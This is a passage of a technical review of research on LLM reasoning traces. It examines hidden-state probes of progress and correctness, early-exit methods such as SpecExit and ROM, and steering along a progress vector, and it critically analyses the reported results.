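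Real traces vary more in length, so counters do worse on them. But the count is easy to find in the hidden states. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, found that from the second layer on, hidden states at the last token of a response encode its length.

A counter would fail on long traces in the same way the probes did. No training trace had more than 16,000 tokens, so a token at position 12,000 was always at least 75 percent of the way through. In a 30,000-token trace, the same position is at 40 percent.

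The ratio also depends on the expected final length, which can be partly predicted from the question. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in a response. Their main tests used ordinary instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predictor estimates the total length from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then counts down by one at each token. Another uses the hidden state at every token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a constant guess was off by 70 tokens on average, the countdown by 44 and the probe at every token by 37. The countdown, which uses only the hidden state from before the response begins, thus achieved more than three quarters of the other probe's improvement over the constant guess. Over 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe at every token beat the countdown by more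 than one token in 13, tied in 2 and lost in 5.

Some of this can be predicted from the question's wording. In the same test, a regression on prompt length and word frequencies achieved about half of the prompt-end probe's gain over a constant guess.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, give a clear example of such a shortcut. They tried to predict the total length of a trace from its first hidden states on 12 tasks, and the predictions were poor on most. The two apparent exceptions were deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list and finding the largest sum of a subsequence. In both, the trace grows with the length of the input, which the model has already read. The prediction failed on a third task, deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. There the trace grows with the path between the points, which the model cannot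 determine before tracing it.

The text also changes in predictable ways as a trace goes on. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained a classifier to predict which reasoning operation a model was performing, using only the operation's relative position in the trace. This worked particularly well for extracting facts from the question and for stating the final answer. A progress probe can likewise estimate position by recognizing text typical of openings and endings. This would fit the finding by Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues that their probes were most certain near the start and end of a trace.

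### Comparing probes with position baselines

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues built several baselines that use no hidden states. The simplest divides the current position by the average final length of the traces in the test set and caps the result at 100 percent. If the average is 4,000 tokens, token 1,000 is at 25 percent. Variants use the average or median for each benchmark. These baselines use the final lengths of the test traces, which a live system wouldn't have, so they are harder to beat than a realistic counter.

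They compared the baselines with the probes on three math benchmarks, at the same positions in the same traces. Up to 16,000 tokens, the best probe for DeepScaleR had a mean absolute error of 15.7 percentage points, against 18.5 for the best average-length baseline. For Qwen3-0.6B the figures were 19.2 and 23.7. The probes therefore beat the average-length baselines by only 3 to 5 points, and the probe figure is the best of six.

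On longer traces, the results depend on the model. For DeepScaleR, the same baseline had an error of 31.7 and the six probes ranged from 32.0 to 42.1, all worse than the roughly 25 from always guessing 50 percent. For Qwen3-0.6B, the best probe had an error of 15.0 and the baseline 22.2. These tests had only 36 and 30 long traces, respectively.

TPV readings sometimes go down within a trace, which a pure counter never does. Eisenstadt and colleagues show a counting problem that the model first solves with one principle and then, from token 665, solves again with the formula for permutations. The predicted progress drops noticeably when the second solution begins. Averaged over the dataset, words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" lower the reading, while "right" and "so" raise it.

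Merzouk and colleagues measured the same effect for their remaining-length probe, using Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The estimate of remaining tokens rose by 73 on average at the 55 places where the model wrote "Wait", and fell by 0.7 at matched positions without such a word. They did not control for the word itself, so the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before more text, which a text classifier could also learn. In their most striking example, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained, so the change was in the right direction but too small.

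Researchers also disagree about the geometry of the signal. A TPV represents progress along a straight line. Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, describe a helix that makes exactly one turn over the whole chain of thought, in models from three families. They found it with Fourier analysis, which splits a changing quantity into waves. Any quantity that drifts steadily from start to finish is strongest at the slowest wave, which has a single cycle, so the method may produce part of the turn. When they disabled the attention heads that contributed most to the signal, the outputs became longer. This suggests that the heads affect length, though damaging a model can lengthen its output for other reasons.

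### Models that write their own progress

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained models to output their progress through the trace. They split math traces written by DeepSeek-R1 into paragraph-like segments and inserted after each segment the percentage of the trace completed so far. They fine-tuned the three small models on these traces, giving the progress-report tokens five times the usual weight.

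The reports occur at fairly regular intervals, so a model could learn to continue the series without using the reasoning. To discourage this, a second version of the training hid each earlier report with a probability that rose from 0 to 50 percent. The table shows the mean absolute error of both versions and two baselines on the math benchmarks. The baseline in the last column extrapolates from the model's previous report. For example, a report of 20 percent at token 1,000 implies 5,000 tokens in total, so this baseline predicts 30 percent at token 1,500.

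| Model | Earlier reports hidden in training | Model's reports | Average length per benchmark | Previous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | No | 0.293 | 0.224 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.291 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | No | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.292 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Yes | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 0.237 | 0.234 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.168 |

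The best result, which Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues round to 0.161 elsewhere, clearly beats the average-length baseline. Most of the others do not, and three of the six are worse than the roughly 0.25 from a constant guess of 50 percent. The second-best result is doubtful, because they report 0.295 for the same DeepScaleR model in another table. Even the best model improves on its own previous report only from 0.168 to 0.162. The early reports may well draw on the content of the reasoning, but the later ones add little.

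Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on the math problems. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.7 percent over the three benchmarks before training and 58.1 percent with the best progress reports. A control model trained on the same traces without any reports scored 57.6 percent, so the reports do not seem to be the cause. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues suspect that the short training context of 2,048 tokens caused some of the drop.

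On logic and other non-math puzzles from the BBEH benchmark, the average-length baselines beat every model, so the models' progress errors of 0.157 to 0.265 are weak evidence of transfer from math. For Qwen3-0.6B, the median length for each task gave an error of 0.008 to 0.009, which is possible only if nearly all traces for a task have the same length. Traces that run into a token limit would produce this pattern, and the fine-tuned models solved at most 1.8 percent of the puzzles. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues do not say how many of these traces finished. If most did not, "progress" in this test is the fraction of the token limit used.

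### One prefix, several values of progress

Even a perfect reading of the hidden states could not always match the label, because continuations sampled from the same prefix differ in length. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore define progress through the expected continuation. They borrow the idea from research on search algorithms, where progress is the work done so far divided by the total work. For a prefix of k tokens and a continuation of τ tokens:

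Progress = k / (k + average of τ)

Suppose a model has written 1,000 tokens and is equally likely to write 500 or 3,000 more. The usual label is 1,000/1,500 = 0.67 in the first case and 1,000/4,000 = 0.25 in the second, with a mean of 0.46. The formula uses the average continuation of 1,750 tokens and gives 1,000/2,750 = 0.36.

The difference affects what a probe learns, because minimizing squared error makes a regressor predict the mean of the labels. A TPV with perfect information would therefore output 0.46 here. The mean label is always at least as high as the formula's value, and the two are equal only when every continuation has the same length. A user who sees 0.46 on a progress bar at token 1,000 would expect about 1,180 more tokens, but the average is 1,750.

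A bucket probe with perfect information would split its probability between the third and seventh buckets, and either prediction would be wrong half the time. In the same example, any single-number estimate would have a mean absolute error of at least 0.21. Part of any progress probe's error is therefore unavoidable, and rollouts can measure how much.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues took 500 traces per model on MATH-500, cut each at six points and sampled eight continuations from each prefix, for a total of 24,000 continuations per model. For each continuation, they computed the progress it implied for the prefix. They then calculated the mean absolute deviation of these values, which is their average distance from their mean.

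| Model | Spread between continuations | Lowest error of the progress reports on math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.065 | 0.280 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.059 | 0.294 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.027 | 0.161 |

The errors are 4 to 6 times the spread, and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues conclude that sampling explains only part of them. This is probably right, but the comparison overstates the room for improvement. The spread comes from the original models on MATH-500 alone, while the errors come from fine-tuned models on a mix that includes harder competition problems, where lengths may be less predictable. Measuring each value against the mean of the same eight continuations also slightly understates the spread. Relative to the progress made, the spread generally shrinks later in the trace, so even a perfect probe would be less reliable early than late.

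In a simpler setting, a probe can get much closer to the limit. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten responses per GSM8K question from Llama-3.1-8B, and their lengths differed from the median by 30 to 35 tokens on average. A probe that read only the prompt had an error 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. But these were short answers from a non-reasoning model, capped at 1,024 tokens.

### Progress through the text and progress on the problem

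A progress bar at 80 percent means that the model has written 80 percent of the words in its trace, not that it has solved most of the problem. In the counting example from the start of the report, the trace reaches the right answer one third of the way through, and a model that accepts a wrong answer still ends at 100 percent.

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) defines the progress of a step as the change in the probability that the model will answer correctly from the current prefix. This probability is the rollout rate that Subhnil and colleagues estimated. If it is 0.5 after the question and then 0.7, 0.4 and 0.95 after three steps, the steps contribute +0.2, −0.3 and +0.55, which add up to the total gain of 0.45. The expected remaining length is a separate quantity in this framework.

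The drop that Eisenstadt and colleagues observed when a model solved a problem for the second time fits a text-based reading better. Starting over means that more text is coming, but it shouldn't make a right answer less likely. Still, a few examples cannot settle the matter, because the two kinds of progress usually rise together. An experiment would have to find prefixes where they come apart, and hold the token count fixed so that a counter gives the same reading for all of them. Four invented prefixes of 1,000 tokens, all from attempts at the same question, show the comparison:

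| State of the reasoning | Average continuation | Progress through the text | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer found, long checks ahead | 1,500 tokens | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Right answer found, about to stop | 100 tokens | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer accepted, about to stop | 100 tokens | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| No answer yet | 1,500 tokens | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A probe that tracks the text would give the second and third prefixes the same high reading, while one that tracks progress on the problem would give the first two the same reading and the third a different one. Researchers could find such prefixes by cutting many attempts at one question at the same token position, sampling perhaps 20 rollouts from each, and recording the length and correctness of every rollout.

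Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues already have much of the data for a first version. MATH-500 comes with an answer key, so they could grade the continuations they sampled and check whether, after controlling for position, a probe's output at each prefix tracks the remaining length or the success rate. But they have only one trace per question, so this version could not separate progress on a problem from the problem's difficulty.

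## Stopping early on a hidden-state signal

A probe that reads hidden states during generation can also determine when to end the trace. Stopping early can save many tokens, but it can also cut the model off at a wrong answer that it might have corrected.

### The exit procedure

Most systems follow the same four steps:

1. Choose the check points, such as the ends of intermediate answers, paragraph breaks or every single token.
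2. At each check point, compute the probe's score from the hidden state.
3. If the score is above a fixed threshold, end the trace. Otherwise let the model continue to the next check point. If no score passes, the trace ends where the model ends it.
4. Obtain an answer from the shortened trace.

Suppose a model writes a trace of 3,000 tokens on a problem whose answer is 46. It states 45 at token 900, 46 at token 1,500 and 46 again at token 2,200, and its final answer is 46. A correctness probe gives these three intermediate answers scores of 0.62, 0.88 and 0.93. The threshold determines what happens:

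| Threshold | The trace ends at | Answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | token 900 | 45 | 70% |
| 0.85 | token 1,500 | 46 | 50% |
| 0.90 | token 2,200 | 46 | 27% |
| 0.95 | token 3,000 | 46 | none |

If the probe is well calibrated, 38 percent of answers that score 0.62 are wrong, so a wrong answer with that score does not mean the probe failed. The rule also treats each score separately, so at a threshold of 0.90 it ignores that the model reached 46 twice, which is itself evidence.

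After stopping a trace early, a system can obtain the answer in two ways. It can take the intermediate answer the trace has just stated, though a program then has to find that answer in the prose. It can also insert the marker that closes the trace and let the model write its conclusion, which is called forced answering. Forced answering works at any point in the trace, but the conclusion uses tokens too. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, ended traces at many different lengths and found that models cut off too early often compensate with a longer conclusion, which cancels some of the saving. They also found that accuracy is unstable when traces are cut off too early.

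### An experiment with finished traces

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure with the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model on MATH, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per trace. They checked whether to stop at the end of each chunk, and when they stopped a trace, they took that chunk's intermediate answer as the final one. Without early exit, the model got 88.6 percent of the problems right. With a threshold of 0.90, accuracy was the same and the traces were 19 percent shorter. With a threshold of 0.85, the traces were 24 percent shorter and accuracy was 88.2 percent, a difference of about two problems in a test set of about 500.

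The number of problems answered correctly changed by a net of two. Stopping early may have caused wrong answers on several problems and preserved right answers that the model would have abandoned on others, but the paper reports only the totals. The thresholds also come from a curve drawn on the test problems, which a user would not have when picking a threshold.

For comparison, they stopped every trace after the same number of chunks. With a similar number of tokens, this gave about 82.5 percent accuracy, against 87.4 percent for the probe with a threshold of 0.80. The gap of about 24 problems is good evidence that the probe adapts to the individual problem. But a fixed number of chunks is an easy baseline to beat. A rule that stops when the model has reached the same answer two or three times in a row also adapts to the problem, without a probe.

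Zhang and colleagues simulated the exits by letting the model finish each trace and then working out where the probe would have cut it. This is a reasonable way to estimate accuracy and length, because the tokens before the cut do not depend on what comes after. But it leaves out the practical difficulties. A live system can detect that a chunk is over only when the model begins the next one, and it also needs a program to extract the answer from the chunk, which Gemini did in this study after the model had finished its traces. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure time.

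### Many checks give many chances to stop at a wrong answer

A threshold that rarely lets a single wrong answer through can still fail often over a whole trace. If each wrong answer has a 5 percent chance of passing and a trace contains six of them before the right one, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

if the scores are independent. To keep the chance for the whole trace at 5 percent, each wrong answer could have only a 0.85 percent chance of passing.

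Early exit reduces accuracy on the hard problems. Suppose a model would solve 100 problems if left alone. Its first intermediate answer is right on 80 of them, but on the other 20 it states six wrong answers first. Early exit then loses about five problems, all among the 20 hard ones. Overall accuracy drops by only 5 points, but the model loses a quarter of the hard problems, which would be difficult to see in the overall score on a benchmark of mostly easy problems.

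Real scores are not independent. Wrong answers in one trace often come from the same misunderstanding, and the probe may give them similar scores. If the scores were identical, the chance would stay at 5 percent, so the true figure is between 5 and 26 percent. It also depends on the number of checks. Zhang and colleagues' AIME traces from the 8-billion-parameter model contained about eight intermediate answers each, most of them wrong.

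For the same reason, a threshold of 0.90 does not mean that 90 percent of the exits are right, even with a well-calibrated probe. Calibration describes all answers with a given score, but the exit happens at the first answer in each trace to pass the threshold. A trace with many wrong answers has many chances to produce one with an inflated score.

### Setting the threshold

Developers should therefore choose the threshold using whole traces, not single answers. They can run the complete exit procedure with several candidate thresholds on problems that resemble the intended use, compare each result with the full traces, and pick the lowest threshold that loses an acceptable number of problems. They should then test that threshold once on new problems. Results from small samples need some caution, because even if early exit spoils none of 100 problems, the true loss rate could still be as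 high as 3 percent.

The threshold is only valid for problems like those the developer used to set it. Zhang and colleagues' probe, trained on MATH, was poorly calibrated on AIME, so a threshold that was safe on MATH could stop many AIME traces at wrong answers. The opposite error is less harmful, because a probe trained on hard problems will score answers to easy ones too low, and the model will waste tokens by continuing but lose no accuracy.

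### A threshold with a guarantee

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, replaced this trial and error with a statistical test based on a general method called Learn then Test. The procedure goes through the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient, testing whether the calibration problems rule out a loss above some tolerance at each one. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the one before it. Because the order is fixed in advance, testing many thresholds does not make it more likely that one passes by luck.

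Suppose a developer has 200 calibration problems and accepts that stopping early may change up to 10 percent of answers. If the true rate were 10 percent, the probability of 12 or fewer changes would be 0.03, and the probability of 13 or fewer would be 0.06. At the usual 5 percent level, a threshold therefore passes if it changes at most 12 answers. If thresholds of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 change 2, 7, 11 and 19 answers, the procedure picks 0.85. With at least 95 percent probability over the choice of calibration problems, the chosen threshold will change no more than 10 percent of answers on new problems. Checking a trace repeatedly does not weaken this guarantee, because each calibration problem counts once, however many check points its trace has.

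Wu and colleagues tried three kinds of linear probe. The first predicts whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now. The second, a final-answer probe, predicts whether the model would give the same answer now as after the full budget. Boppana and colleagues also ended traces early with a probe of this kind. The third multiplies the probability that the current step attempts an answer by the probability that it adds nothing new. All three read the average hidden state of a step, and Wu and colleagues average the scores over ten steps before comparing them with the threshold.

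They prefer agreement with the full-budget answer over correctness as the target. The model can't solve some problems however long it writes, so even the strictest threshold can't guarantee a low error rate. A strict enough threshold can guarantee a low rate of disagreement, because the full trace always agrees with itself. Measuring agreement also requires no answer key. However, the guarantee covers wrong answers too, so if the full trace would have ended at an incorrect answer of 45, stopping early at 45 counts as a success.

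The guarantee is also a little weaker than the 200-problem example suggests.

Wu and colleagues use a loss equal to the probe's score *f* when the early answer differs from the full-budget one, and 1 − *f* when the two agree, rather than counting changed answers directly. If a trace stops at a score of 0.8, the loss is 0.8 for a changed answer and 0.2 for an unchanged one. With a threshold of 0.8, a limit of 0.1 on the average loss, measured where traces stop, would allow up to 12.5 percent of answers to change. The binomial test in the example assumes a loss of either 0 or 1, so it does not strictly apply to this loss.

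The guarantee's most important condition is that new problems come from the same source as the calibration problems. Under that condition, the method cut up to 60 percent of the tokens in three reasoning models' traces without lowering accuracy. On AIME, GPQA and MATH problems, which came from other sources, it saved at most 20 percent of the tokens, and in the worst case it was only as efficient as a fixed token budget.

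### Reading the signal during speculative decoding

An exit rule saves time only if its checks take less time than generating the tokens they remove. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adds almost no time for these checks because it attaches them to speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model verifies all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts the first three, a single pass yields four tokens instead of one. In principle, speculative decoding does not change what the large model writes.

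SpecExit uses a draft model that takes the large model's hidden states as input. Yang and colleagues extended the draft model's last layer to output three numbers alongside its guesses: a confidence score, the progress through the trace and the remaining length. To create training data, they inserted the closing marker after each paragraph of a finished trace until the large model gave its original answer, and discarded the rest of the trace as redundant. Progress therefore rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at the earliest paragraph where the model gives that answer, whereas the TPV measures progress to the end of the trace. The labels come from the model's own answers, not an answer key, so training does not discourage SpecExit from exiting at a wrong answer that the model would have kept.

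The system can stop only at a paragraph break, and only if confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3 and the remaining length is below 200 tokens. All three values are exponentially smoothed, like the progress readings of Eisenstadt and colleagues, so a single high reading rarely ends a trace.

Smoothing partly remedies the problem of repeated checking. Over four benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 85.1 percent accuracy with full traces of about 10,100 tokens. SpecExit without smoothing shortened the traces to 7,100 tokens, but accuracy fell to 80.4 percent. With smoothing, accuracy was 86.3 percent at 8,500 tokens. Without smoothing, single high readings probably ended many traces too early.

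The table compares SpecExit with EAGLE3, a system that uses speculative decoding without early exit, on the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. HumanEval+ contains programming tasks, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, EAGLE3 | Accuracy, SpecExit | Fewer tokens | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 75.3% | 66% | 2.5× |
| MATH-500 | 80.8% | 80.6% | 68% | 1.7× |
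| AIME | 30.0% | 36.7% | 68% | 1.3× |
| HumanEval+ | 78.7% | 81.7% | 42% | 2.9× |
| GPQA | 43.9% | 46.0% | 22% | 1.4× |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.2% | 50.3% | 64% | 2.0× |

Yang and colleagues report 66 percent fewer tokens and a speedup of up to 2.5 times "without compromising accuracy", but both numbers match the GSM8K row, where accuracy is 4 points lower. That loss may not be real. Speculative decoding should leave accuracy unchanged, yet the same model without it scored 76.4 percent on GSM8K and 49.9 percent on ARC-Challenge, differences of 3 and 9 points. The accuracy columns are therefore too inconsistent to show whether SpecExit lowers accuracy by a few points.

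Generating fewer tokens also does not always save time. With SpecExit, the Qwen3 model generated 28 percent fewer tokens on MATH-500 but finished only 7 percent sooner, and on AIME it generated 10 percent fewer tokens but took 10 percent longer. The reported times are totals for a whole benchmark, so a few very long traces may determine them.

### Detecting where useful reasoning ends

In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find the point where reasoning turns from productive to redundant. They used GPT-4o to split traces into solution attempts and grade each attempt. They then labeled every token up to the end of the first correct attempt "efficient" and every later token "overthinking".

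Before they built the detector, they checked whether hidden states carry such a signal. They took 61 traces on MATH problems and, around each boundary, the last 20 efficient tokens and the first 20 overthinking ones. A linear probe on one late layer of Qwen3-8B told the two groups apart with 85.9 percent accuracy. Three kinds of control followed:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Position features only | 50.3% accuracy |
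| Probe after removing position from the hidden states | 86.4% accuracy |
| Word and word-pair counts only | 63.4% accuracy |
| Probe after removing these counts from the hidden states | 84.6% accuracy |
| Probe separating the ends of right and wrong attempts | AUROC 0.87 |
| Word classifier on the same task | AUROC 0.54 |

The position control is easy to pass. If the boundary is at token 1,000, the probe compares tokens 981 to 1,000 with tokens 1,001 to 1,020, and no position feature could separate these across many traces. The control therefore does not show whether a detector run over a whole trace relies on position. The word counts are a weak text baseline, like the TF-IDF classifier that DeBERTa outperformed in Kirin's first test. A fine-tuned language model might do much better.

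Comparing right and wrong attempts is more informative because both end with similar phrases. In the 11 traces that contained a wrong attempt followed by a right one, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.85. But every training trace contains a correct attempt, so the model nearly always revised its wrong answers and kept its right ones. In 279 of 284 traces, the answer stopped changing at the end of the first correct attempt. The probe may therefore detect that the model has settled on an answer rather than that the answer is right.

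The live detector is larger than a linear probe, with 19 to 23 million parameters, but at most 0.25 percent of the size of the model it monitors. It uses an attention layer to combine the hidden states of the whole prefix, and it updates a running memory at every token. When its score passes 0.5, the system deletes everything after the last line or sentence break, closes the trace and prompts for the final answer. A simple linear classifier on the same attention features rarely triggered.

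In 273 of the 284 training traces, the first attempt was correct, so a detector could learn to treat any second attempt as redundant and stop the model when it is about to correct a mistake. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct first attempts into plausible wrong ones, added a correct attempt after them, and labeled everything up to the end of that correct attempt as efficient. On 15 natural traces in which Qwen3-8B corrected itself, the detector trained without the extra data cut 10 too early, and the detector trained with it cut 2. The sample is small, but the effect is large, and the rate on 130 other traces hardly changed.

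Across five models and five benchmarks, ROM shortened outputs by 28 to 77 percent, with a mean of 45 percent, and accuracy was at least as high as with full traces in 22 of the 25 combinations. The place of the cut matters, because cutting traces at a fixed or random point, while keeping the same share of the text and using the same prompt for an answer, lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points on the two models tested. Over 130 problems, the average time per problem, including the detector's running time, fell from 172 to 108 seconds for Qwen3-8B and from 357 to 176 seconds for Gemma-4-12B.

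Early exit sometimes raised accuracy. On 210 attempts at MMLU-Pro questions, ROM corrected 10 of the 49 that Qwen3-8B got wrong with full traces and made 5 of the 161 correct ones wrong. One of these questions was about a mutation far from an enzyme's active site that changes the enzyme's specificity. The model first correctly explained that the mutation alters the protein's shape, but with more reasoning it wrongly concluded that only mutations in the active site matter. ROM ended the trace before this error.

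All of these results use a limit of 8,192 tokens per output, which is short for hard problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B solved 27.0 percent with full traces and 27.3 percent with ROM. The smaller Qwen3 model in the SpecExit study solved 86.7 percent of its AIME problems, possibly from another year, with about 19,600 tokens each. The similar scores under the short limit are therefore weak evidence of how ROM would affect the accuracy of a model that is free to finish. Prompting for an answer at the end of the full traces changed accuracy by only −0.5 to 1.4 points, so ROM's gains do not come merely from producing answers where the model had run out of tokens.

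### Rules that need no probe

Several exit rules use only the model's output, including its token probabilities. DEER pauses at words such as "wait", prompts the model for a trial answer, and scores the model's confidence in it. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He et al., 2025) gives this score as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the trial answer is 46 and the model gives "4" a probability of 0.98 and "6" a probability of 0.90, the score is √(0.98 × 0.90), or 0.94. Answer entropy uses the same trial answer but stops when the probabilities show little uncertainty. Dynasor ignores probabilities and stops when several trial answers in a row agree.

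Wei and colleagues track how highly the model ranks the end-of-thinking marker among all possible next tokens, without using trial answers. One of their four rules ends the trace when the marker enters the top 5, and another ends it when the marker stays in the top 50 for six sentences in a row. They report savings of more than 30 percent with about the same accuracy on AIME and GPQA.

Each trial answer requires the model to generate extra tokens. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DEER shortened the Qwen3 model's GSM8K outputs by 32 percent, but the run took 48 percent longer than with full traces. With the Llama model, DEER reduced the run time on the same benchmark by 23 percent. A probe doesn't need these extra tokens because it reads hidden states the model has already computed.

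It is less clear whether probes also make better decisions. Tan and colleagues compared nine methods on a related task: deciding, before any reasoning, whether the model should reason at all. They gave the model an empty or made-up finished trace and applied each exit signal at that point. On MATH, the correctness probe was better calibrated than DEER for the two smaller distilled Qwen models, with calibration errors of 0.08 and 0.13 against DEER's 0.20 and 0.19. On AIME, it was much worse calibrated, with errors of 0.45 and 0.40 against 0.22 and 0.15. No method was best throughout, and with the 7-billion-parameter model even the probe sometimes did worse than random choice.

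This test is hard for a signal that is normally read from an intermediate answer, because there is no such answer here. The results also somewhat favor the methods with adjustable thresholds, since Tan and colleagues hand-picked the best threshold for each. They found that signals from inside the model, in which they include DEER, entropy and the probe, usually worked better than prompting the model to rate its own confidence.

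Wang and colleagues compared rules for stopping a reasoning trace partway through, as the model generates it. They included the probe of Zhang and colleagues and TERMINATOR, a 2026 system that reads hidden states at every token to detect when the model first arrives at its eventual answer. EAT stops when the entropy after the end-of-thinking marker becomes stable. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, followed by average output length in tokens. A dash means they did not run the method on that model.

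| Method | Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 65.5% / 2,966 | 66.2% / 4,274 |
| Probe of Zhang and colleagues | 65.8% / 2,617 | – |
| TERMINATOR | – | 64.4% / 3,640 |
| Dynasor | 67.4% / 2,556 | 67.3% / 3,795 |
| EAT | 62.8% / 1,976 | 64.2% / 2,858 |
| Rank of the end-of-thinking marker | 64.9% / 2,981 | 65.0% / 4,063 |
| ROM | 67.8% / 1,663 | 68.3% / 2,416 |

Zhang and colleagues' probe saved 12 percent of the tokens on average. On MATH it saved 28 percent, close to the original result, but accuracy was 2.6 points lower. That is a difference of 8 in 300 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. The marker rule saved almost no tokens in this comparison, but Wang and colleagues had to write their own version because no official code was available. They also developed ROM, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

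Dynasor comes closest to ROM in accuracy, and it beats the probe without reading any hidden states. But the lengths in the table leave out its trial answers, which add 24 to 31 percent. Counting these, Dynasor generated more tokens than the full traces contain on both models.

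## Steering along progress and correctness directions

Steering changes the hidden states, usually by adding a chosen vector to them while the model writes, whereas an exit rule only uses them to decide when to stop. Researchers have steered along both progress and correctness directions, partly to try to shorten traces and improve answers, and partly to test whether the model uses the information that probes detect.

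Probe readings alone cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe detects. If a progress reading rises just before a trace ends, the words "So the answer is 46" may have caused both the rise and the ending. Steering edits the hidden state along the probe's direction, which changes the reading while the text so far stays the same. If the model uses the information in that direction, the edit should change its behavior in the expected way. It should also have a larger effect than a random vector of the same length, since almost any large edit changes what a model writes.

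### Adding the progress vector

Eisenstadt and colleagues added a multiple of the TPV, θ, to the last layer's hidden state *h* at each token of the trace:

h′ = h + αθ

Because the probe's reading is θ · h, the edit raises it by a fixed amount:

θ · h′ = θ · h + α‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If it were 0.001, an α of 100 would raise a reading of 0.45 to 0.55. Eisenstadt and colleagues do not report ‖θ‖², so we cannot tell how far their edits moved the reading. They tried α from 0 to 100 and call the effect overclocking.

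Their main example is the problem of counting the ways to seat eight people around a round table if three of them want to sit together. Treating the three as one block leaves six units, which have 5! = 120 circular arrangements. The three can swap places within the block in 3! = 6 ways, for a total of 720. With α at 100, the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model reached 720 in 806 thinking tokens. Without the edit, it kept going back over the problem, mostly in paragraphs that begin with "Wait", and had not settled on an answer after 2,048 tokens. For the ninth Fibonacci number, the same model used 293 tokens with the edit. Without it, the model used 1,872, many of them to rederive the answer, 34, by other methods. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the edit works this well.

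The systematic test used 420 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K, with a strict limit on output tokens. Eisenstadt and colleagues compared the edit with the unedited model, with the shortest of five sampled answers (which takes about five times as much computation), and with a prompt requesting concise reasoning. Each cell below gives the number of correct answers, the number of outputs that contained an answer, and the number that ended before the limit. An output can contain an answer without ending before the limit, because the models often state the answer at the close of the trace. The first table is for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

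| Problems and token limit | No edit | Shortest of five | Concise prompt | α = 100 | α = 100 and concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 512 | 36 / 38 / 28 | 54 / 59 / 43 | 53 / 59 / 52 | 100 / 106 / 94 | 148 / 160 / 142 |
| MATH-500, 1,024 | 154 / 156 / 101 | 146 / 149 / 119 | 211 / 214 / 177 | 201 / 213 / 167 | 256 / 290 / 279 |
| MATH-500, 2,048 | 278 / 280 / 245 | 294 / 305 / 294 | 316 / 321 / 296 | 284 / 296 / 268 | 300 / 337 / 330 |
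| GSM8K, 256 | 12 / 16 / 9 | 39 / 40 / 33 | 16 / 18 / 15 | 36 / 41 / 29 | 45 / 49 / 40 |
| GSM8K, 512 | 221 / 223 / 227 | 237 / 249 / 248 | 224 / 237 / 232 | 245 / 256 / 252 | 247 / 263 / 261 |
| GSM8K, 1,024 | 285 / 298 / 296 | 237 / 249 / 300 | 285 / 299 / 300 | 285 / 299 / 298 | 284 / 298 / 298 |

At the tightest limit on MATH-500, the edit nearly triples the number of correct answers, and adding the concise prompt quadruples it. But an output that hits the limit before stating an answer earns nothing, so under a tight limit anything that shortens traces raises the score. The advantage shrinks as the limit grows. At 2,048 tokens, the edit gives 284 correct answers against 278 without it, and the concise prompt alone gives 316. On GSM8K at 1,024 tokens, nearly every method gets about 285. (The entry for the shortest of five there repeats two counts from the row above, apparently a copying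 error.)

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the edit adds correct answers without raising the error rate. That holds at 512 tokens on MATH-500, where 6 of 106 answers were wrong with the edit, compared with 6 of 59 for the concise prompt. It doesn't hold at 2,048 tokens, where the unedited model got 2 of 280 answers wrong, the edited model 12 of 296, and the edited model with the concise prompt 37 of 337. Some of these extra errors may come from hard problems the other runs never finished. But the combination also had 16 fewer correct answers than the concise prompt alone, so it probably made the model fail on some problems it would otherwise have got right.

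The second table is for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

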